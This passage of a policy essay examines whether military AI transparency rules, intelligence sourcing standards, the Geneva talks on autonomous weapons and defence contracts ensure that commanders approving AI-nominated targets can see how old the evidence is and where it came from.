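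The rules written for AI are more general. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles call for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, uses almost the same words.

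Under NATO's 2021 principles, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". British policy from 2022 requires "relevant individuals" to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to provide ways to achieve this. In 2024, the Ministry of Defence turned that policy into instructions in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI.

| Rule | Who must be able to understand | At what stage | Does it bind? |
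|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles | "relevant personnel" | development and deployment | as Pentagon policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | "relevant personnel" | design of a weapon system | yes, within the Pentagon |
| Political Declaration | "relevant defense personnel" | development | no |
| NATO principles | nobody named | not specified | as a political commitment |
| British rules | "relevant individuals" | design and use | yes, within the ministry |

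None of these rules clearly gives the person approving a target a right to know the facts behind it. An engineer who can open the training data counts as "relevant personnel", so a force could comply while the commander sees only a label and a score. "Data sources" may also mean the kinds of data a system uses, not details such as the date of the photograph used for Building 31. An audit can take place months after a strike, too late to inform the approval.

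One provision of Directive 3000.09 comes closer to what operators need, requiring an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them clear feedback on the system's status. That feedback would include a fault like the broken IFF system on USS Gettysburg. However, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions software that cues and prioritises targets for an operator, but a platform like Maven, which fires nothing itself, is probably not a weapon system.

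The directive was still in force early in 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cited the 2023 version. It is less clear how much weight the ethical principles, including traceability, now have. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 did not expressly withdraw them, but it redefined "responsible AI" around objective models and freedom to use those models for any lawful purpose.

### An older model from intelligence analysis

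US intelligence agencies wrote better rules for their own reports long before these AI principles. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. It lists the "age and continued currency of information" among the factors that can affect a source's quality. A companion, Directive 206, requires source citations in finished reports and covers descriptions of each source and summaries of the sources' overall strength.

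These directives bind the agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, and readers of a report receive the information along with its conclusions. An analyst who wrote a report about the naval compound at Minab would have had to say where that description came from. But the directives apply to finished analytic reports, and a line in a targeting database or a box in Maven doesn't obviously count as one. A claim can therefore lose its sourcing when it moves from a report to a targeting record.

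Extending the standard to target records would be a modest change, since the agencies already know how to write such descriptions. Writing them for thousands of old records whose original sources nobody remembers would be harder.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft from the talks' group of governmental experts, describes lethal autonomous weapons systems as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A decision-support system seems to fall outside that description because a person approves the target.

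Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the draft depends on whether a person intervenes, regardless of what that person knows. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person only sets the parameters of the target. But if an officer spends 20 seconds on each name before clicking "accept", the officer has intervened, and the draft probably doesn't cover the system.

The draft asked states to make sure operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, to reduce bias in data and automation bias, and to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". An interface could be understandable and still not show how old the data is.

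The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a later draft, from July, that went further by requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC called these requirements essential because, together with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, they put the existing law against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

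The experts adopted their final text by consensus on the night of 4–5 September, and it included none of the four. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, which also lost its references to design and development. The United States wanted flexibility on points including human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

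A week later the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the text was still based on the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria complaining that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute and Russia saying that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

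The review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a call by 163 states for negotiations. Even a binding protocol would not cover systems like Maven or Lavender unless states widen the description of the systems it applies to.

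### Summits, resolutions and bills

Other forums cover military AI as a whole, but they don't bind anyone. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on AI in the military domain, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution arranged informal exchanges between states in Geneva.

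A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Congress could do more than any of these forums about American systems. Democratic lawmakers have introduced bills to curb the Pentagon's use of AI, and a draft House bill would give a committee the report on Minab. But limits on what AI may do would not settle what an approved system must show its operator, and a report to Congress arrives after the strike. Congress could pass a short law requiring every target nomination to include the date of its evidence and the number of independent sources behind it. Commanders would need an exception for immediate self-defence, and Congress would have to ensure that it did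 not cover a list of buildings prepared weeks in advance.

### Who answers for the data under a contract

Palantir may well be right that its contracts don't make it responsible for the data in Maven. A contract can decide which party checks a database, pays for a repair or adds a warning, but it can't transfer the duty to verify a target away from the state and the people who plan or decide on the attack. If the government agrees that the supplier doesn't have to look for old records, someone in the government has to do it.

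American law gives military contractors considerable protection. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open an escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

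That last condition gives a supplier some reason to disclose a known weakness, such as a display that drops the dates of records. But the warning goes to the government, and the rule doesn't ensure that it reaches an operator. The offence of dereliction doesn't ensure this either, because it applies only to people subject to military law and not to a company's software designers.

The January 2026 strategy ordered officials to include "any lawful use" terms that define what the military may do with a product in the Pentagon's AI contracts. Contracts could be equally specific about data, requiring the software to keep every item's collection date and origin through fusion and to show "not checked" wherever no check has taken place. They could also let the government refuse any new version that does badly in a test with planted errors.
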